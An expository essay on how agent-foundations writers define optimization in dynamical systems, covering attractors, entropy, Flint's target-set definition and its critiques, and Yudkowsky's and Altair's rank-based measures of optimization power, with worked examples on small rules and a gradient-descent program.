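# Definitions of optimization in dynamical systems, and whether optimization requires a goal-directed agent

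## Dynamical systems, attractors and the question about agents

In engineering and computer science, to optimize something is to make it as good as possible by a stated standard. For example, a factory manager might increase the number of nails produced per unit of cost, or a program might search for the input that gives a function its smallest value. The word has a wider sense in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to define agents and goals mathematically. *Optimization*, a page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. Several writers have tried to define this wider sense precisely for systems that change by a fixed rule. They disagree about whether it requires an agent, which is roughly something that acts because of what it is trying to bring about.

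A ball released anywhere inside a valley rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. A builder with a blueprint, materials and enough food turns a heap of timber into a house. Both examples are adapted from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), the best-known attempt to define optimization. In both, many different starting arrangements lead to a narrow range of final ones, even after a disturbance. If someone pushes the ball back up the slope, it rolls down again, and if someone pulls down a wall overnight, the builder puts it back in the morning. But only the builder has a goal, which makes it difficult to say whether optimization requires an agent.

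If optimization is only this kind of convergence, the ball in the valley is optimizing, and optimization does not require an agent. A definition that counts the builder but not the ball needs a criterion besides convergence.

### States, rules and trajectories

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and an update rule that takes each state to the next. Alex Altair stresses in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that a state covers the entire system at one moment. The state of a ball on a slope must include its velocity as well as its position, because the ball may be moving up or down. How much else a state should include depends on the system. In one of Altair's examples, a probe rolls to the bottom of a crater on a distant planet, and the shape of the ground and Newton's mechanics are probably enough to model it. In another, a rocket carries samples home from the same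 planet, and a model of the rocket may have to include how its atoms are arranged into molecules.

*Introduction to Finite Dynamical Systems* (Richard, 2019) defines a system with finitely many states as a function f from a set X to itself. From a starting state x, the system passes through f(x), then f(f(x)), and so on. This sequence is the trajectory of x, and fⁿ(x) is the state after n steps. The system is deterministic, so each state has exactly one successor, but it can have several predecessors or none. Trajectories can therefore merge but never split, and convergence depends on this asymmetry.

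A fixed point is a state that the rule does not change, so f(x) = x. The ball at rest on the valley floor is at a fixed point. A cycle is a set of states that the system visits repeatedly in the same order. A limit cycle usually means a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach. Francis Heylighen's example in *Attractors* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1998) is the pendulum of a spring-driven clock, which settles into the same swing from different starting positions.

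A repeating path is not necessarily a limit cycle. *The ground of optimization* gives a satellite in orbit as an example of one, but this fits poorly with Flint's point elsewhere in the essay that a satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new one. Flint's second description matches the standard usage, because the orbit repeats but does not attract nearby trajectories.

### What an attractor is

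An attractor is a region to which trajectories converge, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Heylighen compares attractors to lakes and basins to the land that drains into them, so where the rain falls determines which lake it reaches.

The exact definition takes more care. John Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) give a standard version for a closed, non-empty set of states A. A neighbourhood of A is a set that contains A with some margin around it. Then A is an attracting set if it meets three conditions:

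1. Invariance: the rule maps A exactly onto itself, f(A) = A.
2. Stability: for every neighbourhood U of A there is a smaller neighbourhood V such that a trajectory starting in V never leaves U.
3. Attraction: A has some neighbourhood from which every trajectory converges to A.

Invariance, stability and attraction are independent conditions, and Milnor gives examples in which each one fails while the other two hold. The rule f(x) = x/2 on the number line draws everything into the interval from −1 to 1 and lets nothing escape, but it shrinks that interval to half its length, so invariance fails. Stability fails for a point that moves round a circle in one direction and slows to a halt only at the top. Every trajectory converges to the top, but one that starts just past it must first travel almost the whole way round. Attraction fails for the rule f(x) = x(1 − sin²(π/x)), with f(0) = 0, which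 has fixed points at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, approaching 0. A trajectory that begins near 0 stays near 0 but need not converge to it.

An attracting set can also contain states that matter little to where trajectories end up. Under f(x) = x²(3 − 2x), the whole interval from 0 to 1 is attracting, but every trajectory that starts in or near it converges to 0 or 1, except the one that starts at exactly 1/2. Most definitions of an attractor therefore also require every part of it to be essential in some way, though they differ on what makes a part essential.

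Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition of an attractor and offered one based on a measure. A measure assigns a size to sets of states, such as length on a line, volume in space, or, for a finite set, the share of all states that the set contains. Milnor calls A an attractor if the states whose trajectories converge to it have total measure above zero, and if no smaller closed set attracts the same states, up to a set of measure zero. This definition allows for a few exceptional starting states. In his example, the quadratic rule x² − 1.401155…, almost every trajectory converges to one definite set, but exceptional starting states lie arbitrarily close to every point of that set, so most earlier definitions gave the rule no attractor.

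The phrase "a narrow range of final states" is also meaningful only given a measure. For example, we need some way to measure size before we can say that the valley floor is small compared with the whole valley.

None of these terms implies a purpose. In a footnote to the 2001 notes, Milnor recalls his surprise when a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word "attractor" because it suggested a supernatural or goal-seeking mechanism. He replies that the word "simply describes where typical orbits actually go" (an orbit is a trajectory). That settles what mathematicians mean by an attractor, but not whether a system counts as optimizing just because of where its trajectories go.

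### Entropy in bits

Convergence can also be described by what an observer does not know. Suppose the starting state is uncertain and each state x has probability p(x). The entropy of that distribution, which Claude Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all states and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. Entropy is zero only when one state is certain. For n possible states it is greatest when all are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ n, so eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits. Shuffling the probabilities among the states leaves it unchanged.

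Entropy in this sense is a property of a probability distribution over states, not of a single state. To track it over time, one applies the rule to the whole distribution, so each state's new probability is the sum of the old probabilities of the states that lead to it. Under a deterministic rule, this entropy can fall or stay the same but never rise, because merging trajectories combine their probabilities, while each state has only one successor and so its probability is never split.

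### Three rules on eight states

Three rules on the states 0 to 7 illustrate these terms. The halving rule replaces x with x/2, rounded down. The rotation rule adds 1, except that it sends 7 to 0. The confinement rule cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and separately through 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Under the halving rule, 7 goes to 3, then to 1, then to 0, and stays there. Every other state also reaches 0 within three steps, so 0 is a fixed point whose basin is the entire state space. If all eight states are equally likely at the start, four (0 to 3) are equally likely after one step, two (0 and 1) after two steps, and only 0 remains after three. The entropy falls by exactly one bit at each of these steps because halving and rounding down deletes the last binary digit, so that 110 (six) becomes 011 (three), and that digit held one bit of information about where the system began.

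The rotation rule loses no information. Each state has exactly one predecessor, so each step only rearranges the probabilities among the states, and someone who knows the present state can work out the starting state after any number of steps. The confinement rule is reversible in the same way. A system that starts in the group 0–3 always stays there, but an observer who knows only the group starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the state, and that uncertainty never decreases.

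| Rule | Where trajectories end up | Entropy after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, uniform start | After someone moves the state by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | the fixed point 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 bits | back at 0 within three steps |
| Rotation | one cycle of eight states | 3, 3, 3, 3 bits | ahead of or behind its old course for good |
| Confinement | one of two cycles of four states | 3, 3, 3, 3 bits | out of step for good, or in the other group for good |

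The fall in entropy depends on the starting distribution as well as on the rule, because entropy falls when different possible trajectories merge. If the halving rule starts from a state known to be 7, there is only one possible trajectory, so the entropy stays at zero even though the state moves from 7 to 0.

Every trajectory in a finite deterministic system eventually repeats a state and then follows a cycle. DDLab's *State-space and basins of attraction*, part of the website for a program used to study discrete networks, calls each such cycle an attractor and the states leading into it a transient. The halving rule has transients, and four of its states, 4 to 7, have no predecessor. The other two rules have no transients, so each of their basins is only a cycle, a case DDLab's description includes.

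This is a problem for equating optimization with having an attractor. The eight states are discrete, so a set of them can serve as its own neighbourhood. Under the confinement rule, the group 0–3 therefore meets all the conditions in Milnor's notes. The rule maps the group onto itself, a trajectory that starts inside never leaves, and every trajectory in the neighbourhood "converges" to the group because it is already there. A similar problem arises in continuous systems. Milnor's 1985 paper points out that the attractor of an irrational rotation of a circle is the whole circle, so there is nothing outside it to attract. More generally, when a rule preserves measure, every attractor is identical to the set of states it attracts, except for a set of measure zero. Heylighen's wording is stricter, since he requires a region that the system "can enter but not leave", and no trajectory enters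 the group 0–3 from outside.

The ball and the builder each have an attractor and a basin larger than the target set, the small set of states where trajectories end. Flint's definition requires this difference in size. It counts a system as optimizing if it tends from a larger basin to a small target set despite disturbance. Of the three rules, only the halving rule qualifies.

### System, optimizer, agent

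Disputes about the ball often confuse three questions: whether the system as a whole optimizes, whether some part of it does the optimizing, and whether that part is an agent. Someone who denies that the ball optimizes may mean only that nothing in the valley is trying to do anything. That is a claim about agents, and it leaves open whether the ball and valley together optimize.

Dovetail uses separate terms for these ideas. "Optimization" is the general phenomenon. An "optimizing system" is one whose trajectory moves up some given ranking of its states, which differs from Flint's test. An "optimizer" is a region within the system to which the optimization can be attributed, and the term applies only where the states have parts with locations. An agent is a special type of optimization process that, unlike the ball, is "trying" (Dovetail's quotation marks) to bring about the change.

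For the builder, the intuitive answer to all three questions is yes. For the ball, Flint answers yes to the first, but no part of the valley stands out as the optimizer. The halving rule is similar. Its state can be split into three binary digits, but the rule shifts them all alike, and none of them drives the others to zero. Flint goes further and argues that the question of which part is the optimizer often has no answer, so one should ask only about the whole system. Other writers start from an agent's preferences and measure optimization by how well the outcome satisfies them.

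No formal definition of optimization is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from the same site as Dovetail's glossary, says this and adds that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. It lists several cases that any definition has to handle. One is triviality, where someone can declare afterwards that whatever a system did was its target. The rotation rule would then "optimize" for being at 5 whenever it happens to be at 5, and every system would count as an optimizer. A definition can avoid this by requiring that the target be fixed in advance, or that other starting states also lead to it.

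Simple attractors pose the opposite problem, because they satisfy most proposed definitions too easily. People care about optimization because it seems unusual or impressive, and a number that halves until it reaches zero is neither. *Defining optimization* still includes attractors, and describes the more interesting optimizers as the ones that people call agents. The ball and the builder are then both optimizers, but the disagreement shifts to what counts as an agent, for which the proposed criteria also differ.

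## Optimization as convergence to a small target set

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system in words. With f for the update rule, B for the basin and T for the target set, his definition comes to three conditions:

1. Size: T is smaller than B.
2. Convergence: from every state x in B, the trajectory f(x), f(f(x)) and so on ends up in T.
3. Persistence: if something replaces the current state with another state y, the trajectory from y also ends up in T, at least for some range of replacements.

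Flint also wants the system to be physically closed, so that it contains both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. On a building site, for example, the timber alone would not explain why planks rise into walls. He applies the same rule to a computer that searches for the lowest value of a function. Its states are the physical arrangements of the machine's atoms, not the numbers it might output, because a description of those numbers alone would leave out the machine that carries out the search.

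A closed system eventually runs down, as when the builders run out of food. To deal with this, Flint suggests amending the definition either to assume an outside power source or to require convergence only up to a stated time.

Condition 2 is a little stronger than Flint's phrase "evolve towards" because it requires the system to stay in the target set after reaching it. The rotation rule, which adds 1 and sends 7 back to 0, reaches 5 from every start within seven steps, and does so again after any push. If passing through the target were enough, the rule would be optimizing for 5 and for every other number. One early commenter on the essay pointed out that if a system only gets closer and closer to its target, "towards" needs some measure of distance from the target. But if every state has a distance, it is unclear why the definition should single out a target set at all.

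### Four wordings

Flint words the definition differently in different parts of the essay.

| Part of the essay | What the system is | Sizes | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | a physically closed system that contains both sides of the optimization | small target set, broad basin | the tendency survives it |
| Introduction | a process in which "some part of the universe" moves predictably | small target set, broad basin | the tendency survives it |
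| Main definition | any system | basin larger than the target set | the tendency towards the same target set survives it |
| Billiard-ball example | any system | target set small relative to the basin | the system still moves towards the same target set |

Another commenter noticed that these wordings are close but not equivalent, and that none of them specifies how large the target set and the basin should be. For example, suppose a rule on the states 0 to 7 sends 7 to 6 and leaves every other state unchanged. Let the target set be 0 to 6 and the basin be all eight states. The basin is larger than the target set, and every trajectory ends in the target set, even if the system is pushed to another state. The rule therefore satisfies the main definition, although it changes only one state. It fails the other three wordings because seven states out of eight is not a small set.

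The opening summary also requires the system to be closed, which the introduction does not. If a description includes timber being built into a house but leaves out the builders, the timber fits only the introduction's definition, as a part of the universe moving predictably towards a small target set.

### The square-root program

Flint's first worked example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It uses gradient descent to minimize (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2 or −√2 and positive everywhere else. At each step, the program computes the slope at the current estimate, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate. It stops when the absolute value of the slope is less than 10⁻⁸.

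At the starting estimate of 1.0, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1 + 0.004 = 1.004. The one after that is about 1.00798. Near √2, each step removes 1.6% of the remaining error, and the program stops after roughly 1,300 steps.

Flint is interested in what happens if someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer, but this one recovers. If someone changes the estimate to 10, the next values are 6.08 and 5.23, and the estimates continue down to √2. Flint adds that, given time to converge fully, the program will output exactly the same digits as an undisturbed run. When a reader questioned the last digit, Flint agreed that most numerical algorithms are not quite that stable. With the stopping rule in his code, the program halts about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ below √2 when it approaches from below, and about as far above √2 when it approaches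 from above. The target set is thus a very short interval rather than a single number. The program corrects the estimate only while it is running, so a value overwritten after it stops stays wrong.

Flint writes that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever", and he takes the starting states to be all the values that a floating-point variable can hold (floating point is the usual computer format for numbers with fractions). This is too strong. Substituting the slope into the update gives

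x → x(1.008 − 0.004x²),

so each step multiplies the estimate by 1.008 − 0.004x². This factor is 1 when x² = 2, which is why the program settles there. It is 0 when x² = 252, at x ≈ 15.87, and negative beyond that, so larger estimates jump to the other side of zero. It reaches −1 when x² = 502, at x ≈ 22.41. Beyond that point each jump lands further from zero than the last.

| Starting estimate | Result |
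|---|---|
| 0, or within about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of it | stops at once, where it started |
| above that, up to 15.87 | √2 |
| 15.88 to 20.99 | −√2 |
| 21.00 to 22.12 | √2 |
| 22.13 to 22.40 | one root or the other, in ever narrower bands |
| 22.41 and above | grows without limit |

Negative starts mirror positive ones, so a start of −1 goes to −√2. There are also tiny gaps between the bands, where an estimate jumps almost exactly to zero and the program stops. Starting from 23, the estimates are −25.5, 40.5, −225 and 45,400, and a few steps later the computer can no longer represent them.

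Zero is a special case because the function has a local peak there, where the slope is zero. An estimate slightly away from zero would grow by 0.8% per step and eventually reach a root, but the stopping rule ends the run before the estimate can move.

The program is still an optimizing system. If the target set contains both roots, the basin is everything between −22.4 and 22.4 except zero and the tiny gaps. If the set contains only √2, as in Flint's account, the basin is smaller and split into separate pieces, and overwriting 1.4 with −1 pushes the system out of it. Both versions fit Flint's general remark that every basin has an edge beyond which the system goes somewhere else.

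The example also shows that the result depends on what counts as part of the state. Suppose someone overwrites the step size instead of the estimate. For a step size s, each step near √2 multiplies the error by 1 − 16s, so the program converges only if s lies between 0 and 0.125. At 0.2, the error more than doubles at each step near the root, and nearby estimates no longer converge to √2. At −0.001, the program climbs instead of descending, and an estimate of 1 drifts to zero. Flint acknowledges that the program is robust only to changes in the estimate.

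### Houses, billiard balls and satellites

In the house-building example, Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing the builders, their food and beds, a power supply, materials, a blueprint, and instructions and incentives to build. The basin is the set of all arrangements with viable humans and usable materials, and the target set is the set of arrangements in which a house matches the blueprint. The builders replace a missing wall, but the system cannot recover if someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber so thoroughly that no builders remain.

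The target set here is small only relative to the vastly larger number of arrangements of the same atoms that contain no house. It still includes an enormous number of physical states, because the blueprint fixes the walls and the roof but not where the builders stand afterwards or where the sawdust settles. The system keeps moving among these states after the house is finished.

Flint offers billiard balls as an example that does not meet his definition. If someone moves one ball while the others are still bouncing around, they all come to rest in a different arrangement, so he concludes that the table has no target set. This rules out any particular final arrangement as the target, but not the set of all states in which every ball is at rest. Friction brings the balls to that set from any start and returns them to it after any push, and the set is tiny compared with all the combinations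 of positions and velocities. Elsewhere, Flint accepts target sets with many members, such as the low points of a valley, where a push may change which one the ball reaches. Taken literally, then, his definition makes a billiard table an optimizing system whose target is stillness. Leaving velocity out of the state would remove this target, but then the state would no longer determine what happens next.

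Flint also denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system, which conflicts with his use of one as an example of a limit cycle. The denial is correct for a satellite that meets no air resistance. The size of its orbit depends on its energy. For each kilogram of satellite this is

E = v²/2 − GM/r = −GM/(2a),

where v is its speed, r its distance from the Earth's centre, GM a constant that measures the Earth's pull, and a half the length of the orbit. Gravity converts speed into height and back again, but leaves E unchanged. A push that changes E therefore changes the orbit permanently. For example, a satellite 400 kilometres up travels at about 7.7 kilometres per second. If a forward push adds 10 metres per second, the far side of its orbit rises by about 35 kilometres and stays there. Every orbit has others like it on all sides, and none of them draws in its neighbours. The pendulum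 of a spring-driven clock does return to its usual swing, because friction takes away extra energy and the spring replaces what is missing.

Air resistance changes the answer for a real satellite in low orbit. A commenter on the essay observed that such a satellite slowly loses energy and ends up as wreckage on the ground, from a wide range of orbits and despite most pushes. With the wreckage as the target set, the satellite resembles the ball in the valley. If thrusters keep the satellite in its assigned orbit, that orbit can be the target set, and drag becomes one of the disturbances. The commenter treated billiards the same way. On a frictionless table with pockets, the balls would keep bouncing until nearly all had dropped in, so one could call the pockets the target and friction the disturbance.

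These cases show that "optimizing" describes a system together with a boundary and a target set. To show that a system is not optimizing, one has to rule out every suitable target set, not only the most obvious one. Flint does this for the undamped satellite but not for the billiard table.

### Whether the disturbance condition adds anything

In a later review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the disturbance clause is redundant. A disturbance puts the system into a different state. If that state is still in the basin, the system goes to the target set, as it does from every state in the basin. If the state is outside the basin, Flint's definition doesn't require the system to reach the target set. Without the clause, Kosoy says, the definition describes an attractor, so the essay's value has to come from what Flint does with that concept.

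The argument is correct if the basin has some width around its trajectories, but a basin can be infinitely thin. For example, a ball rolled up a hill can have exactly enough speed to come to rest on the summit. Each starting point on the slope has one such speed, and these combinations of position and speed form a set much larger than the single state of resting on top. Every state in the set leads to the summit, so the size and convergence conditions hold. But almost any push, however slight, sends the ball over the top or back down. Of Flint's conditions, only the disturbance clause excludes this case. Standard definitions of an attractor also exclude it, because they require an attractor to draw in a whole neighbourhood of states. The clause is therefore redundant if "basin" has its usual technical meaning, which supports Kosoy's larger point that Flint has described an attractor.

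A system that is disturbed repeatedly may never reach the target set, even if every disturbance leaves it inside the basin. Under the halving rule, a system that starts at 7 needs three steps to reach 0. If someone resets it to 7 after every second step, it cycles through 7, 3 and 1 and never reaches 0. To guarantee arrival under continuing disturbance, a definition would have to specify how often disturbances occur, and Flint's does not.

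Flint mostly accepts the comparison with attractors. He says that an optimizing system is a dynamical system with one or more attractors, and elsewhere that the two ideas are very close. The main difference is that he requires the basin to be larger than the target set, which excludes both the confinement rule and a capped bottle of water.

He also writes that he did not yet know whether the theory covers systems that converge along some dimensions but not others. Kosoy replies that it does, and that this is completely standard. For example, under the rule that sends (x, y) to (x/2, y), x shrinks towards zero while y never changes, so every trajectory approaches the line x = 0. The target set is that whole line, just as the builders' target set includes every position of the sawdust.

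### How small is small

Kosoy's objection doesn't affect the size condition, but Flint never says how to measure size. In reply to a comment, he suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the target set with that of the basin. A rock that stays wherever someone puts it would score zero, because its target set and basin are the same. But this comparison requires a measure on the states, and the result can vary greatly depending on which measure is used.

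In the square-root program, for example, the basin for the two roots is about 45 units long on the number line, while the two intervals where the program stops have a combined length of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the target set is tiny compared with the basin. Another way to measure size is to count floating-point numbers, which Flint names as the starting states. In Python's standard format, these numbers are denser near zero, with about as many between 1 and 2 as between 1,024 and 2,048. Counted this way, fewer than 2% of all possible starts reach either root, because nearly half are so close to zero that the program stops immediately and about half are so large that it diverges.

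One commenter proposed a way to enlarge the basin without changing anything of interest, which is to add dummy variables that the rule resets to zero at every step. Suppose the state of the halving rule includes a second number from 0 to 7, which the rule always sets to 0. There are now 64 states instead of eight, but still only one target state, so the target set falls from an eighth of the basin to a sixty-fourth even though the halving is no more effective. Enough dummy variables would make any converging system look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

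The commenter tentatively suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of the system, in the spirit of Occam's razor. This would exclude obvious padding, but two people might still disagree about which description is simplest. The commenter hoped for a guarantee that the two people's answers would differ by no more than a constant factor, but doubted that one existed. Flint's insistence on physical states narrows the choice, but one still has to decide how much of the surroundings to include and how finely to divide them.

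The choice of measure matters less if the question is only whether a system optimizes. Under the halving rule, a single state is a smaller set than all eight states, whatever positive weights they are given. But the measure matters a great deal for claims that one system optimizes more strongly than another, or that a target set is small enough for the system to count as optimizing.

### Solvers that take no steps towards the answer

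Some methods find the best value of a function without improving a guess. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can work out the slope as 2(x − 3), set it to zero and solve for x = 3. It has no early estimate that someone could overwrite to see whether it recovers. Another commenter on Flint's essay regarded such methods as the most serious problem with the definition. Mathematicians usually state an optimization problem as finding the highest or lowest value of a function, without mentioning time. The commenter argued that it would be surprising if solving such a problem had to involve time. A program that tests many candidates in parallel and picks the best raises the same difficulty.

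One possible reply is that direct methods often contain an iterative step. The quadratic formula, for instance, needs a square root, which a computer may find by successive approximation. But this step converges on the square root, which is only part of the original problem, so the whole method may not fit Flint's definition even though the step does.

Another reply is to use "maximizing" for finding the highest value by any method and "optimizing" for moving from a given state to a better one. This distinction is consistent, and it suits a theory about systems that change over time. But adopting it means conceding that Flint's definition covers only some of what computer scientists call optimization, although he set out to identify what optimization algorithms and builders have in common.

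The third reply is that a direct solver does have a trajectory. It runs on a computer that passes through a series of physical states, and the first of these can serve as the starting state. The case then fits the form of the definition, but it usually fails the disturbance condition, because if someone alters the formula while the program is solving it, the program will usually give the wrong answer and stop. A program that instead solves the problem in a loop, starting each pass from a protected copy of the formula, satisfies the definition because it corrects a damaged answer on the next pass.

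A loop that repeatedly writes 1.41421356 into a variable and does nothing else also meets Flint's definition. The variable reaches that number from any starting value and returns to it if overwritten. The loop therefore has the unlimited basin that Flint mistakenly claimed for gradient descent, even though its programmer had already found the root. Flint's definition covers systems that reliably reach a result, whether or not anything in the system works out what the result should be.

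### Starting states of a different kind

A related objection is that Flint's definition applies only when the target set is a smaller part of the starting set. The ball meets this condition because its starting and final states are all positions and velocities of the same ball, and the bottom of the valley lies inside the basin. But if a solver's possible starts are formulas and its possible results are numbers, the two sets have no members in common, and the definition does not apply.

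Flint's rule about physical states can resolve this problem. A formula and a number are both patterns in one machine's memory, so both can be described using a single set of states, those of the whole machine. The target set is then every machine state in which the program has finished and its output is the right answer to the problem stored in its input. The basin is every state in which a working machine holds a solvable problem and is ready to run, together with the states that follow. Those later states include the finished ones, so the target set lies inside the basin, as it does for the ball.

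This repair creates two difficulties. First, the right answer differs from problem to problem, so the target set consists of matching pairs of problems and answers. Describing that set requires knowing what the input means, whereas describing the bottom of a valley requires no interpretation. Second, the states now include every detail of the machine, so the comparison of sizes depends even more on how one counts them. For example, doubling a machine's unused memory vastly enlarges its set of states without changing which problems it solves.

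## Optimization as a rise in an ordering of states

Flint's definition sorts states into those inside the target set and those outside it. An older approach ranks all states from worse to better and measures how far up the ranking a system gets. A house with three walls can then rank above a heap of timber, even if the target is a house with four walls.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a measure in his 2008 essay *Optimization* and developed it later that year in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

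### Counting the states that are at least as good

Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure how many there are, which for a finite set can be simple counting. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm:

score(x) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes).

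An outcome in the best millionth of the ranking scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a working vehicle, so the car scores extremely high, even though a few arrangements would be faster or safer.

For the halving rule, suppose that lower numbers rank better. A system that starts at 5 goes to 2, then 1, then 0.

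| State | States at least as good | Share of all eight | Score in bits | Gain over the previous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 6/8 | 0.415 | – |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 3/8 | 1.415 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 2/8 | 2 | 0.585 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 3 | 1 |

Altair calls the score of a state its absolute optimization, and the difference between two scores relative optimization. A system that starts at 0 and stays there scores 3 bits but gains nothing, while one that goes from 5 to 0 gains 2.585 bits. The gain does not depend on how many states are worse than the starting one. If the numbers ran from 0 to 15, every score in the table would be one bit higher, but going from 5 to 0 would still gain log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, because 5 would still be the sixth-best state and 0 the best.

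Even a state picked at random from the eight has a positive score on average, 1.09 bits, because only the worst state scores zero. Altair admits some unease about this in a footnote, and expects the gain to be more useful.

A ranking also solves the problem of dummy variables. If the halving rule includes the extra number that always resets to zero, and the ranking doesn't depend on that number, eight of the 64 states tie for best. Reaching one of them therefore still scores 3 bits.

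These scores do not measure effort. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, imagines two equally easy-to-press buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Their scores differ enormously. Similarly, a commenter on Yudkowsky's first essay pointed out that an exhaustive search usually comes out as the best method if one ignores the resources it uses. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately. He suggests dividing the bits by the resources used and treating the result as a measure of intelligence, which is why he considers evolution stupid by human standards despite what it has produced.

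### The choice of baseline

Counting treats all states as equally likely. Altair's version allows any baseline distribution p:

Ω(x) = −log₂ (total probability under p of the states that rank at least as high as x).

Yudkowsky also allowed measures other than counting, and described them as the probabilities of outcomes in the absence of optimization. For Altair, the baseline represents whatever someone knows or assumes about the system. The ordering must make every pair of states comparable, though ties are allowed, and if a ranks below b and b below c, then a must rank below c. If sequences of three coin tosses are ranked by the number of heads, three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score 1 bit because half of the eight possible sequences have at least two.

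The baseline can change the result completely. Suppose an observer knows that the halving rule has already run for some number of steps from a random start, and uses the resulting distribution as the baseline.

| Baseline | Score of 5 | Score of 2 | Score of 1 | Score of 0 | Gain from 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps: 0 to 7 equally likely | 0.415 | 1.415 | 2 | 3 | 2.585 |
| One step: 0 to 3 equally likely | 0 | 0.415 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
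| Two steps: 0 and 1 equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three steps: 0 certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trajectory is the same in every row, but the measured optimization falls as the baseline includes more of the rule's effect.

Altair accepts this. Anyone who knows a crater is there would expect a probe to roll to the bottom, so he judges the result against the other landscapes the probe might have landed on, where it would probably have stayed near its landing spot. For the rocket that returns samples to Earth, he considers several baselines. One treats every location in the space between the two planets as equally likely for the samples, and another includes only the orbits the rocket could reach with its fuel. The same landing scores lower against the second baseline.

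In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a critic objected that, on this view, nothing is an optimizer to someone who knows everything. Altair replied that the baseline is meant to describe a world without the optimizer, and that one can use it without believing it. He added that a system optimizes, by his definition, when its state moves up an ordering, and that the bits measure only how much it optimizes. This partly answers the objection, because a move up the ordering never produces a negative gain, whatever the baseline. But the baseline can reduce the gain to zero, as in the last row of the table, and comparisons between systems are meaningless unless their baselines are comparable.

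Another commenter argued that finding the right baseline is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco takes more optimization in a desert than in Berkeley, but a baseline that reflects this must already contain the information about difficulty that the measure was supposed to provide.

For systems that tend to rise anyway, Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) suggests subtracting the average gain over many starting states from the gain of a particular trajectory, and calls the result counterfactual optimization. With the uniform baseline, the halving rule gains 1.912 bits on average over its eight starts. A trajectory from 5 therefore has a counterfactual optimization of 0.673 bits, and a trajectory from 0 has −1.912 bits, although it stays in the best state throughout. If the average covers all the starts, the corrected values average zero for any system, so they can show which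 trajectories did better than usual for the system but not whether the system as a whole optimizes.

### What is lost when only rank counts

An ordering doesn't show how much better one state is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. One action always achieves the middle outcome, while another achieves the best half the time and the worst half the time. The first action is worth 3 on average and the second 2, but the second has the higher average optimization score, 0.792 bits against 0.585.

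*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a comparison that ranks alone cannot settle. One agent reaches the best state half the time and the third-best half the time. Another reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. Converting ranks into bits settles the comparison, but the result depends on the baseline probabilities of the states. If there are four equally likely states, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the baseline probabilities are 20%, 1%, 40% and 39%, from best to worst, the first averages 1.52 bits and the second 2.23. The baseline therefore determines the numerical value of each state, as a utility function would, although nobody chose it to express how much the states are worth.

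Time causes a similar difficulty, according to the same essay, because one must choose when to measure a system that keeps changing, and ranks cannot be averaged over a trajectory. One can take the highest, lowest or median rank, but the highest favours a system that reaches a very good state once, and the lowest favours one that only avoids bad states. Requiring every step to be an improvement would exclude any system that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. Adding up Altair's bits over time avoids these problems but turns optimization into maximizing a numerical reward, so the essay doubts that orderings are useful on their own. Altair argues against combining the states of a trajectory at all, because if an earlier event matters, the later state will include a memory of it.

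*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to add utilities to Yudkowsky's formula. It measures utility relative to the worst outcome, and replaces the probability of outcomes at least as good as x with the share of expected utility they contribute under the baseline. This is meant to give more credit for a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best. With three outcomes, however, the new formula always gives the second-best a score of zero, because the worst contributes nothing and the top two therefore account for all the expected utility.

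The review instead rejects the formula because an outcome with no chance of happening can change the scores. Adding a sufficiently terrible outcome drives the scores towards Yudkowsky's original ones, not towards zero as the review claims. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10, adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus a million raises the score of the second-best outcome from 0 to about 0.585 bits, which is its score by rank alone. The objection still holds, since an impossible outcome should make no difference.

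The review also considers John Wentworth's result that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing expected description length. If each outcome x has a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x), where u(x) is its utility, an efficient code describes x in a constant number of bits minus u(x). Each extra unit of utility saves one bit. But the size of a unit is arbitrary, so multiplying all utilities by ten represents the same preferences while multiplying the number of bits saved by ten.

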